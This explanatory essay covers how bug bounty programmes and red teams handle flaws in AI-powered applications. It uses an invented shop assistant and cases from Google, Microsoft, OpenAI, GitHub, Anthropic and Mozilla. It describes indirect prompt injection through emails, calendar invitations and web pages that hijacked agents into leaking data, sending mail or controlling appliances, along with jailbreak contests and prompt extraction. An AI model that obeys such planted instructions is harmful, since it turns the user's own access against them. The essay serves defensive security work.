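# How bug bounty programmes and internal red teams must change to cover AI-powered applications

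## How bug bounties and red teams work, and what a language-model feature changes

A bug bounty programme is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders who find security flaws in its products and report them privately. It is the paid form of a vulnerability disclosure programme, a published channel for anyone to report flaws. Programmes commonly add a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the testing rules. Many larger companies also employ an internal red team, whose staff attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do.

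Bug bounties and red teams were developed for software that people wrote line by line and that does the same thing every time it runs. Companies are now adding language-model features to that software. These are parts whose behaviour depends on a large language model's output, such as a chat window or an assistant that answers mail. They can leak data and misuse their access much as ordinary software can, but the flaws responsible fit badly into programmes' existing process for receiving, rating and fixing flaws.

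### The life of an ordinary report

Suppose an online shop's order page doesn't check who is requesting an order, so any logged-in customer can open any other customer's order. A researcher who notices this sends the shop's bounty programme a description of the flaw and the steps to demonstrate it. The steps are the most important part of the report. GitHub, the code-hosting company, accepts a video as a supplement but requires written step-by-step instructions, and may close a report that offers only the video.

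The next stage is triage, in which somebody checks the report, reproduces the flaw, rates it and sends it to the team that can fix it. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a public handbook page from another code-hosting company, describes the stages in unusual detail. Staff at HackerOne, the firm that manages the programme, review the report first and work with the researcher until they can confirm the flaw. A GitLab security engineer on weekly rotation then takes over, closes duplicates and invalid reports, and scores the rest under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that turns facts about a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account, into a number and a severity from low to critical. The engineer opens a confidential ticket with a due date and brings in the managers responsible for the affected feature.

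The size of a bounty depends on the flaw's severity. For flaws of medium severity or above, GitLab pays part of the bounty at triage and the rest when the fix ships or after 30 days, whichever comes first. One colleague must approve an award for a low or medium flaw, and two must approve one for a high or critical flaw. At GitHub, two engineers must also agree on the severity and amount before payment, though they rate severity by GitHub's own guidelines instead of CVSS. At Microsoft, the assessment typically takes two weeks, and a separate bounty team then decides on the award. Microsoft's product engineers start on a fix while the security staff are still assessing the flaw's severity, as research manager Andrew Paverd explained in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024).

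In the shop's case, the fix is to add one missing check, perhaps a few lines of code. An engineer repeats the researcher's steps, gets a refusal where the other customer's order used to appear, and closes the report. GitLab waits 90 days after a patch before it makes the details public. Flaws in its released product also get a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability, so everyone who runs the software can check whether they have the fix.

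Only the first researcher to report a flaw normally gets the bounty. Brown and Jaycox (2024), of Google, call this the "first reporter wins" approach in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. At Microsoft, the first eligible submission gets the award and later reports of the same issue count as duplicates, but an outsider can still collect if Microsoft already knew of the flaw internally and had not yet released a fix. The rule keeps a company from paying twice for one repair and gives researchers a reason to report early. There are exceptions for duplicates that add something. Microsoft may pay a supplement for one that contains new information, and GitLab pays the difference between the two severities to a later reporter who demonstrates a worse impact. The scheme depends on a triager being able to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw, which is easy enough when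 the flaw is a missing check on one page.

### Two meanings of "red team"

In the older sense of the term, a red team simulates an attack on an organisation. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a group authorised to imitate an adversary, show what a successful attack would do, and show the defenders what works against it. The team targets the whole organisation and can use any weak point. It might start by sending a deceptive email to an accountant and end up in the payroll database.

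In the newer sense, a red team probes an AI model or product for bad behaviour. NIST (2025) defines AI red teaming as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, that looks for flaws including undesirable behaviour and risks of misuse. There may be no network to break into, and the finding may be an insult or dangerous advice. The interview study *Organization Matters* (2025) had 17 participants in China, including people who tested for racial and religious bias and one who tested a system for psychological therapy. It excluded two candidates who tested AI for textile factories because defective cloth does not harm users, a distinction that a traditional red team would be unlikely to make.

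*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 to look for conventional security flaws and ways to fool classifiers. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products and was increasingly testing for harmful content. Its members play both attackers and ordinary users who come to harm unintentionally, such as a distressed person who turns to a chatbot for help. Product teams fix the problems that the red team finds.

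Elsewhere, AI red teams and traditional red teams have had little to do with each other. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reviews 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about traditional red teaming. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, but none reported scanning for conventional software flaws or exploiting them. None of the traditional papers described a team exploiting an AI component. Published papers are a rough guide to what working teams do, since much of that work stays confidential. Still, a mail assistant connected to an order database needs both kinds of testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed to a search for flaws in the model, neglecting the system and the people around it.

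### From language model to agent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, until it has produced an answer. On its own it only produces text. Developers turn it into a feature by building software around it. They write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on what the feature is for and what it must refuse, which normally comes before the user's words and is hidden from the user. They may also supply tools, which are functions in the surrounding software, such as looking up an order or sending an email. The model calls a tool by writing text in an agreed format. The software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then produces its next answer or tool call. A feature that can act through tools in this way is an agent.

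Every tool result is also an input, and some of those inputs come from strangers. In security, a trust boundary is the point where data or instructions pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Text crosses such a boundary whenever an agent reads a web page or an email.

Attacks on these features differ first in who supplies the hostile text. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. The result is often only a content issue, meaning harmful, false or offensive output that breaches no security boundary, which is one reason Google at first excluded jailbreaks from its bounty programme. In direct prompt injection, the user's input overrides the developer's instructions, for instance to expose the system prompt or misuse a tool. The two attacks overlap, and NIST classes both as attacks by the system's primary user.

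In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a document, web page or email that the model later reads on a user's behalf, so the user is often the victim. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case that the company's own automated attacker found in testing. A user asked a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

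### A support assistant that leaks orders

Suppose the invented shop has repaired its order page and now installs a support assistant, an agent that automatically reads incoming email, looks up orders and sends replies. A researcher reports that an email from a stranger can make the assistant send out a customer's order details. The attack works in 8 of 100 trials.

The attack causes the same harm the order page used to cause. It is zero-click, meaning that neither the victim nor any employee has to do anything. It is also an indirect prompt injection. The email's sender is in a sense talking to the assistant, but the assistant acts on the shop's behalf, and the sender's text has crossed a trust boundary to steer tools that have the shop's access.

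The attack success rate is the share of repeated attempts in which an attack works, here eight in 100. That figure is also invented, but it is plausible. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was successfully attacked at least once, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

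These rates average over many different attacks by people of varying skill, whereas the shop's rate comes from one mail that the researcher sent 100 times. A single well-made attack could succeed far more often than the average. But the contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The models they tested have since been replaced by newer ones, and the competition has continued with those. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injection against agents in production.

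### Three assumptions that fail

Ordinary programmes assume that software can keep instructions apart from data, and engineers know what to do when it fails to. In SQL injection, the classic failure, text that a visitor enters on a website runs as a command in the site's database. The cure is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why comparing the two misleads people. A language model receives the system prompt, the customer's question and a stranger's email as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token. Developers can mark the email as data and train the model to give such passages less weight. Both measures help,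 but in David C's view they impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one.

A patch may therefore not close the flaw, contrary to the second assumption that programmes make. Sinha and colleagues observe that a small code change often fixes a conventional vulnerability, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. They concede that conventional security has a few such cases, including Spectre, a family of processor flaws that the industry can contain but not remove. After its automated attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI retrained the agent's model and strengthened the safeguards around it. In the post reporting these changes, it called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Bullwinkel and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, an old class of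 memory error that layered defences have made much rarer but not eliminated.

David C recommends that a model processing someone's text have no more privileges than that person has. If the lookup tool returned only the verified sender's own orders, a stranger's email could still confuse the assistant, but the assistant couldn't retrieve any other customer's details. This would properly fix the leak in ordinary code, and the assistant would lose little usefulness because it seldom needs to see one customer's orders while answering another. Agents that need wide access to be useful are harder to restrict. If the shop instead retrains its model or changes the model's instructions, and the leak falls from 8 trials in 100 to 1, the people running a bounty programme that pays the balance "when the fix ships" must decide whether the change counts as a fix.

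The remaining assumption is that a flaw behaves the same way each time. Conventional software does have intermittent bugs, but triage treats them as exceptions. GitLab tells its engineers that they should ideally reproduce a flaw before involving the product team, because without reliable steps it is hard to find the cause or check a repair. Model output varies even when the request, the model and the settings stay the same. Brown and Jaycox write that Google's staff sometimes cannot reproduce the behaviour even from a careful report with a clear video. The staff then cannot tell whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the fault appears only about once in a hundred tries. Later tuning of the model can also make an issue disappear and come back.

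If an engineer at the shop sent the researcher's email to the assistant five times, all five replies would probably be harmless, and the engineer, following ordinary triage practice, might well close a valid report. Five harmless replies after a supposed fix would be equally weak evidence that the fix had worked.

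## Which AI failures count: security flaws, jailbreaks and harmful output

Besides leaking orders, the shop's support assistant might swear when a customer provokes it, promise a refund right that doesn't exist, or explain something dangerous to a stranger who words the request cleverly. Researchers will report all of these failures, so the shop has to decide which ones its bounty programme covers before it can rate or pay for any.

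Published programmes mostly sort failures into security flaws, jailbreaks and content issues. A security flaw lets somebody breach confidentiality, integrity or access, such as by reading another customer's order, changing a record without permission or taking a service offline. The classes overlap because a jailbreak is a technique, while the other two are outcomes. A thief could use a jailbreak to help steal somebody's data, and a model can misinform a customer who has done nothing unusual. It is therefore safer to classify a report by what happened, and to whom, than by how the researcher caused it.

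### Where four companies draw the line

Red Hat, which sells open-source software and ships AI models with it, uses the simplest test. It treats a weakness as a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. It classes unexpected behaviour that harms none of these and falls outside the model's documented purpose as an "AI safety" issue rather than a security vulnerability, however bad the output.

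OpenAI's bounty rules of July 2024 were close to that position. They excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless those issues had an "additional directly verifiable security impact". OpenAI still extended its safe harbour to people who studied model behaviour under the policy, so they had legal protection even though they would normally get no reward.

Microsoft also judges a prompt injection by its security impact, such as whether the attacker can take another user's data. But its security staff look at content too. Microsoft places each content report in or out of scope for investigation and gives it no severity rating. Its list of concerns has eleven categories:

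- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) harm
- information integrity
- election integrity
- sexual content
- hate speech
- self-harm
- incitement to violence
- inappropriate language
- fairness
- malicious uses
- child sexual exploitation and abuse material

Some categories have thresholds. Output about biological weapons must contain information that is not readily available to the public, and false information must come with an intent to deceive. Microsoft also considers how the user interacted with the model and the depth of its answer, and concentrates on finished services rather than experimental ones. Its security centre cannot accept reports of child abuse material and sends people to other channels. Any company that copies the list should include that exception, because a researcher who attached evidence in the usual way could be passing on illegal images.

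Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in March 2025, counted a prompt injection if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account or assets. They counted the recovery of training data if the data was sensitive and not public. They did not count jailbreaks and factual errors in the user's own session, text that looked like copyrighted material, or harmful answers already available online. Google (2023) had already published the last two exclusions when it first set out its AI rules.

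In October 2025 Google moved these reports into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues (a model acting against its developer's intentions). However, the programme accepts attacks that modify a victim's data or leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and an injected instruction can make an agent do either. The exclusion therefore probably covers only the injection itself, and an attack like the one on the shop's assistant may still earn a reward if it has one of these effects.

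### Why a leaked system prompt usually isn't a flaw

Microsoft's classification does not count extracting a service's system prompt, by any method, as a vulnerability, although researchers who get a chatbot to print these hidden instructions often assume that it is one. Microsoft gives no reason, but the neighbouring entry suggests one. That entry treats extracting another user's input as a vulnerability, with a severity that depends on how confidential the input is. Such an attack exposes one customer's secret to another, whereas a system prompt contains the developer's own instructions, and a patient user can work out many of them from the way the service behaves.

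A developer can also choose not to keep the prompt secret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its system prompts and says in a July 2026 post on jailbreaks that it does not intend to prevent people from extracting them.

Prompt extraction becomes a security problem when a developer has put a real secret in the prompt, such as the password to the order database. Google's rules of March 2025 accepted prompt extraction only when the extracted text contained sensitive information. A company with Microsoft's rule could reach the same result by treating the exposed password as a separate flaw. Google's wording is still the better model for a small programme, because a researcher who reads it knows to report the password but not the instructions around it.

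### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

When Google began paying for reports of AI flaws, Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who performs it, so its impact on users is hard to assess. Second, Google finds it hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, and its programme pays only the first reporter. Third, there may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any given model, so blocking them all may be impossible. If all of this is right, an open bounty would mean endless payments for reports of uncertain harm, with no lasting fix. Brown and Jaycox consider a bounty a poor way to deal with jailbreaks, but they do not deny that jailbreaks do damage.

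Most jailbreaks affect only the user's own session, which is reason enough not to count the trivial ones. Someone who gets a chatbot to swear at them has harmed nobody. But a user can also act on the chatbot's answer outside the session. Accurate instructions for spreading a disease endanger people who have never used the chatbot, and working attack code endangers anyone who runs the software it targets.

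The useful measure of such output is how much it adds to what the user could already get elsewhere. Google applies a rough version of this measure by excluding answers already available online. Anthropic applies a finer one in its draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026. It first assesses how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and goes no further if the jailbreak adds nothing. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021 would have helped an attacker greatly, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. The same finding today would give an attacker nothing, since every scanner detects the flaw. Google's staff could therefore assess impact, but they would need experts in the dangerous subject, and their assessments would go out of date.

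A jailbreak can also harm users who had no part in it. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Decoder attributes the ban to a jailbreak. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. The case is so far an extreme one, and the disruption came from the government's reaction rather than from anything a model wrote, but it is evidence against the idea that a jailbreak affects only one session.

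Two jailbreaks may use the same trick in different words, or look alike but work for different reasons. This makes it hard to apply the rule that only the first reporter is paid, but Google could have changed that rule. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, a programme for generative AI flaws that does pay for jailbreaks. When duplicates of medium or higher severity arrive within seven days of the first report, 0DIN splits the bounty among the researchers. For low-severity flaws, the second reporter gets half the bounty and the third gets a fifth. Mozilla still has to decide what counts as a duplicate, but the decision matters less because a researcher whose report is judged a duplicate can still be paid.

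A contest avoids most of the problem because the organiser can set a list of forbidden questions and pay the first person to get them all answered, without comparing that person's method with many others.

Google's rivals agree with it that the supply of jailbreaks is endless. Anthropic concedes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to them, according to a remark quoted by The Decoder. But jailbreaks differ enormously in how hard they are to find.

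Anthropic has tested this with bounties for "universal" jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a whole range of forbidden requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two rounds, both on a Claude model guarded by classifiers, separate AI systems that screen its inputs and outputs. In the first round, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. None succeeded, but the prototype was hardly usable because it refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more tolerant version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the task. Four of them got through all eight questions, the first on the sixth day, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal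 jailbreak.

An automatic grader told contestants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. Both rounds also used versions of Claude that are long out of date, so the exact counts matter little. But a company can pay for and learn from one universal jailbreak every several thousand hours. Even with a narrow definition, Anthropic still had to use judgement. All four winners had cleared the same eight questions, but it ruled that one method was universal, another was borderline and the other two fell short.

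Google's argument therefore holds against an open offer to pay for any jailbreak, but it does not rule out a bounty for a small, dangerous class of jailbreaks, with the questions fixed in advance. Brown and Jaycox seem to have anticipated this. They planned research grants for selected people to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and spot duplicates.

*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) reaffirms Google's exclusion and adds a reason for it. It directs content concerns to the feedback function inside each product, which records the user's context and the model version. Google's safety staff need both to find out why the model misbehaved, and they usually fix the problem by training the whole model further. This is a good reason to send most content reports somewhere other than the bounty inbox, and the shop could do the same with a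 "report this answer" button, but it has no bearing on whether to pay people who find the rare dangerous outputs.

### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI (2023) opened its first bounty programme on 11 April 2023 and limited it to conventional security. It asked researchers to report model safety problems through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that such problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Addressing them requires research, but a bounty programme sends reports to engineers who ship patches. The quoted sentence was still in the rules in July 2024, under a heading in capitals with an instruction to stop and read it.

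On 25 March 2026 the company launched a public Safety Bug Bounty next to the security one. It accepts risks of abuse and harm that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Agents come first in the list that OpenAI (2026) published:

- **Agents.** The programme covers attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do harm or leak the user's sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers an OpenAI agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other harmful agent actions where the researcher can point to plausible and material harm. Connections made through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside tools, are included, but testers must respect the terms of the outside services.
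- **OpenAI's secrets.** This covers model output that gives away proprietary information related to reasoning, and flaws that expose other proprietary information.
- **Account and platform integrity.** Examples are getting round controls against automated use, manipulating the signals that mark an account as trustworthy, and evading a suspension or ban.

OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks. It also excludes breaches of content policy with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as a model using rude language or returning information anyone could find with a search engine. A flaw outside the listed categories may earn a reward, decided case by case, if it opens a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

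That last condition repeats the 2023 objection. OpenAI has not decided that model behaviour in general suits a bounty, but its products have begun to act on people's behalf, so some failures of behaviour, such as a hijacked browser agent, now have an identifiable victim and a feasible fix. A chatbot that its own user has talked into swearing still has neither.

The safety and security bounty teams triage reports together and may move one from one programme to the other, depending on its scope and on who owns the problem. The only boundary fixed in advance is that reports of access to features or data beyond a user's permissions go to the security programme. Sharing triage matters because companies classify the same failure differently. The email that makes the shop's assistant leak orders would be a security vulnerability at Microsoft, while at OpenAI it most closely matches the first category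 of the safety programme. Researchers can't be expected to know this, and don't need to if the two teams transfer reports between programmes.

OpenAI's public programme has produced few publicly known results so far. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts six rewarded findings since the programme began, which it dates to July 2025. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust, but it is also possible that too few people know of the programme or that OpenAI is reluctant to pay. The post favours having both OpenAI and Google accept jailbreaks that yield dangerous information.

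### Private bounties for the dangerous cases

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through private programmes. In August 2025 it invited applications for a bounty on GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), participants had to find one prompt that would get ten biological and chemical safety questions answered from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. They needed an invitation or a successful application, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers and findings. A second campaign in April 2026 was narrower, with five questions and a single product, the desktop version of the coding tool Codex running GPT-5.5. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned these campaigns into a continuing private programme for GPT-5.6 and later frontier models, and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

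Anthropic's standing programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, has much the same design. It offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past Anthropic's classifiers and extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted participants see the questions and get free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers. As well as finding jailbreaks to fix, the programme's stated aims include continuously checking how well the safeguards work and testing whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks. Reports can therefore be worth buying even if the supply of jailbreaks never runs out. Since July 2026 Anthropic has also taken reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne.

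These programmes restrict what participants can disclose. Anthropic's participants may reveal that they took part, but they may not publish a jailbreak without consent, even one that the company has fixed. Some rule of this kind is unavoidable, because publishing a jailbreak could give others a working method for extracting weapons advice. But it means that outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of how well the safeguards work.

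Through 0DIN, Mozilla buys reports of flaws in other companies' products. Its October 2026 terms divide these into model flaws and application flaws. A model flaw must lie in the model itself, such as a jailbreak, an escape from the closed environment where the model runs code, or theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). An application flaw must start with a prompt injection and end in an unauthorised action, which 0DIN classifies as reading data, changing data or running code. The shop's leak would be a read violation if the shop's software were in scope.

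Mozilla also adjusts its scope by model. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists prompt extraction at $100 but marks it "N/A" for every listed model, so in practice Mozilla's position is close to Microsoft's. Jailbreaks that yield advice about illegal drugs earn nothing on any of the listed Claude models, and on xAI's Grok models copyright violations are excluded as well. Google's Gemini models are listed without such limits. Mozilla can therefore pay a researcher for a Gemini jailbreak that Google would not buy. Google may still hear of it, because 0DIN tries to notify the vendor once it has a contract with the researcher.

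A researcher who is unsure whether a finding qualifies can first send 0DIN a short abstract and get an answer on scope and the likely bounty within three business days. Other programmes could easily offer the same check, which could help because so many disputes about AI reports are about scope.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the shop now receives four reports about its assistant.

The first researcher got the assistant to insult them. This is a content issue, and OpenAI's rules exclude it almost word for word. Microsoft has a category for inappropriate language and might look into it. The shop should thank the researcher and pass the transcript to the assistant's maintainers. The answer changes if a stranger's email can make the assistant insult *other* customers, because an outsider then controls what the shop sends under its own name. Under Red Hat's test, that is arguably a loss of integrity.

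In another report, the assistant cites an invented statute and wrongly tells a customer that they have no right to return a faulty kettle. There was no attacker and no jailbreak. Google's rules of March 2025 excluded factual errors in a user's own session, and Microsoft's category for false information doesn't fit well either, since nobody meant to deceive. Yet of the four reported failures, this one may cost the shop the most, because customers will act on the advice. It is a product defect for support and legal staff to handle quickly, outside the bounty. It would become a security flaw if someone had planted the false rule in a document that the assistant consults for all customers.

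The leaked system prompt is easier to judge. If it contains only instructions about tone and refunds, the shop can close the report. If it contains a password, the shop should accept the report, change the password and move it out of the prompt.

The last researcher has persuaded the assistant to give detailed advice on growing a dangerous microbe. This is a jailbreak that led to a content issue, and the usual reasons for ignoring both are weak here because the possible victims are members of the public. How serious the report is depends on whether the advice is correct and goes beyond what someone could find with a search. Nobody at an online shop can judge that, and the staff should not try to find out by asking the assistant for more. They should keep the transcript out of the ordinary ticket system, where dozens of people could read it, and send it to someone who can assess it, most likely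 at the company that supplies the model.

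## Whose flaw it is: untrusted content, user choice and outside suppliers

Another company trained the model behind the shop's assistant, a third may have written the connector that fetches the mail, and strangers write much of the text that the assistant reads. When an email makes the assistant leak an order, each party can plausibly blame another.

The trust boundary on the old order page was easy to find, because the page should have checked who was asking and didn't. An indirect prompt injection often involves no such missing check. Anyone may email the shop, reading email is the assistant's job, and the assistant has permission to use both the lookup tool and the tool that sends the reply. The breach happens between these permitted steps, when the model treats a stranger's sentence as an instruction. A company could draw the boundary where the text comes in, where the model reads it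 or where a tool acts on it. It could also draw it at the person who asked the assistant to read the text, as GitHub has done.

### GitHub's rule and two others

In May 2026 GitHub published a "shared responsibility" rule for its bounty programme. Many reports described a user who came to harm after dealing with an attacker's content, such as a malicious repository (a project's store of code). GitHub considers these reports often accurate but wrong about where the security boundary lies. If the victim has to seek out and engage with the attacker's content, the boundary is "the user's decision to trust that content". GitHub gives four examples:

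| Case | GitHub's reason for leaving it with the user |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection through content that the user chose to give an AI tool | The user decided to trust the content |
| Git hooks or filters (scripts that Git starts automatically) running code in a repository that the user checked out | Git works this way by design |
| Malicious content in a repository that the user cloned, meaning copied to their own machine | Cloning is an act of trust |
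| Unexpected model output from untrusted input | The user chose to provide the input |

GitHub still wants to hear about ways to get past a real security control that affect users who have not actively trusted anything malicious.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker, according to the October 2026 version of its *Copilot Bounty Program*. OpenAI's safety bounty covers a third party's text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent, so eligibility depends on who wrote the text as well as who is harmed. Neither rule depends on whether the victim chose the content. Microsoft does exclude flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions", but asking an assistant to summarise a document is neither extensive nor unlikely. If the document makes the assistant send the user's private mail to the document's author, the attack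 qualifies under both rules, while GitHub's table, read literally, leaves the user to bear the loss.

GitHub's detailed rules for Copilot, its coding assistant, are more generous than the table. In November 2026 GitHub excluded reports showing only that untrusted content can influence Copilot's output. An injection could still qualify if it gave the attacker extra privileges, exposed another customer's or repository's data, or caused an action without a confirmation the product requires. This applied even when the user had chosen the content. A researcher who had read only the May post might well have decided not to report a valid finding.

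### Does choosing to read something mean trusting it?

GitHub's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The attack works only if the victim actively engages with content that the attacker controls.
2. Someone who actively engages with content has decided to trust it.
3. Harm that follows from a user's decision to trust content does not bypass GitHub's security controls.
4. The attack is therefore not a vulnerability in GitHub.

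The argument is strong when the user runs code. GitHub hosts more than 600 million repositories and cannot vouch for them all. A programmer who clones a project and runs its build script is running a stranger's program on their machine, and ought to know it. A bounty for reporting this would reward people for demonstrating Git's documented behaviour.

The second premise is much weaker when the user only wants something read. People often ask an AI tool to look over unfamiliar code because they don't trust it yet. But GitHub lists "asking an AI tool to analyze untrusted code" as an example of engaging with an attacker's content, which would make it impossible to inspect anything without vouching for it first. GitHub's own Copilot rules describe what the coding agent reads as "untrusted input". The third premise also has a gap, because the user picks the content but GitHub decides what Copilot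 can do after reading it.

When a user asks a tool to analyse a repository, the first premise holds because the user picked the repository. GitHub's exclusion is reasonable if hidden text only makes the tool praise bad code, because the user can still check the code and nobody knows how to stop all such influence. But the user never agreed to let the tool copy a password from another of their repositories, so the exclusion shouldn't cover that.

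GitHub applies much the same rule to its coding agent, which works on a task in an environment limited to one repository. GitHub pays nothing for reports of steering the agent inside that repository. A report is eligible if the agent reaches a repository, secret or network resource outside it, or if the agent's changes get into a protected branch without the required review.

Companies have also paid bounties for similar attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three coding agents, including GitHub's, through the titles, descriptions and comments attached to a project. Outsiders can often add such text to a public project, so the owner who set the agent to work may not have chosen what it reads.

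**An agent opens a page the user never saw.** A user asks a browser agent to compare kettles. The agent follows a link to an unfamiliar site, where hidden text makes it give away the user's address. The first premise fails because the agent, not the user, chose the page. Someone who switches on a browsing agent trusts the agent and its maker, not the pages it opens. GitHub could reply that this person still accepts the risk of bad pages, but if that were enough to shift responsibility, the maker would hardly ever be responsible. OpenAI's category explicitly includes browser agents, and GitHub's exception for users who have not actively trusted anything seems to fit too.

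**An assistant reads unsolicited mail.** This is the shop's zero-click case, where neither the customer nor any employee chose anything. The attack is a reportable flaw under all three companies' tests, though OpenAI also requires that it work often enough. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's examples of qualifying bugs include similar attacks, such as an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends the attacker a summary of the victim's email.

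### Malicious calendar invitations

A calendar invitation falls between these cases, because the user asks to see the calendar but does not choose what strangers put in it. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested Google's Gemini assistants by planting instructions in invitations, emails and shared documents, using only their own accounts. Asking an everyday question about meetings or email was enough to expose the assistant to the planted text.

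The assistants read abuse aloud, promoted an investment and deleted an appointment. They also sent meeting titles and an email's subject line to an outside server. In a flat with connected appliances, Gemini opened the windows and switched on the boiler. On Android phones, an attack could reveal the user's approximate location or start a Zoom call that streamed video of them. The paper describes 14 scenarios, but one, disinformation, comes from earlier work, and the paper presents another, a self-spreading worm, as something attackers could build.

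Nassi and colleagues used their own judgement to rate the threats, and reported 73% as high to critical risk, although their list gives ten out of 14, or 71%. The ratings are high largely because an attacker needs little more than a laptop and the victim's email address.

The researchers call these "1/2-click" attacks. The victim has to do something, but only something people do several times a day. In some rating schemes, a flaw's severity depends partly on whether the victim must act. These attacks matter to GitHub's argument because they show that an attack can require a user's action without requiring the user to decide to trust the attacker.

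The victims could have set Google Calendar to add invitations automatically only from known senders, and GitHub's rule makes users responsible for configuring their own environment securely. Nassi and colleagues argue that most people probably keep the default. Google also warns that the stricter setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from using it. Nor would it stop a spouse, a boss or a former friend who is already a known sender. Nassi and colleagues conclude that an assistant's maker can't rely on users to make up for its weaknesses, since most are not security experts and may not understand the permissions they grant. This is convincing for a consumer assistant. GitHub can fairly expect more of programmers, though perhaps not of all 180 million people it counts as developers.

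Google received the report through its bounty programme on 22 February 2025 and asked for 90 days to deal with it. It extended user confirmations for sensitive actions, tightened its handling of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It then reran the researchers' attacks with many variations. In its published response, Google did not blame the victims' choices. It called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video, but it also credited the researchers with helping to "shut down a novel prompt injection attack".

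Accepting ownership did not end the problem. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* mentions another weakness in Gemini, which the security firm Miggo described in January 2026, that also let attackers leak private data through calendar invitations.

Google's confirmations let users decide whether an action goes ahead, which is a much better reason for shifting responsibility to them than the choice of content that GitHub's table relies on. Elsewhere in its Copilot rules, GitHub also holds users responsible for a change if Copilot described it and they accepted it, but it accepts reports of changes that go through without the normal confirmation as valid. This is fair only if users can see what they are approving. If a summary leaves out the stranger's order details, an employee who clicks "send" has not agreed to leak them.

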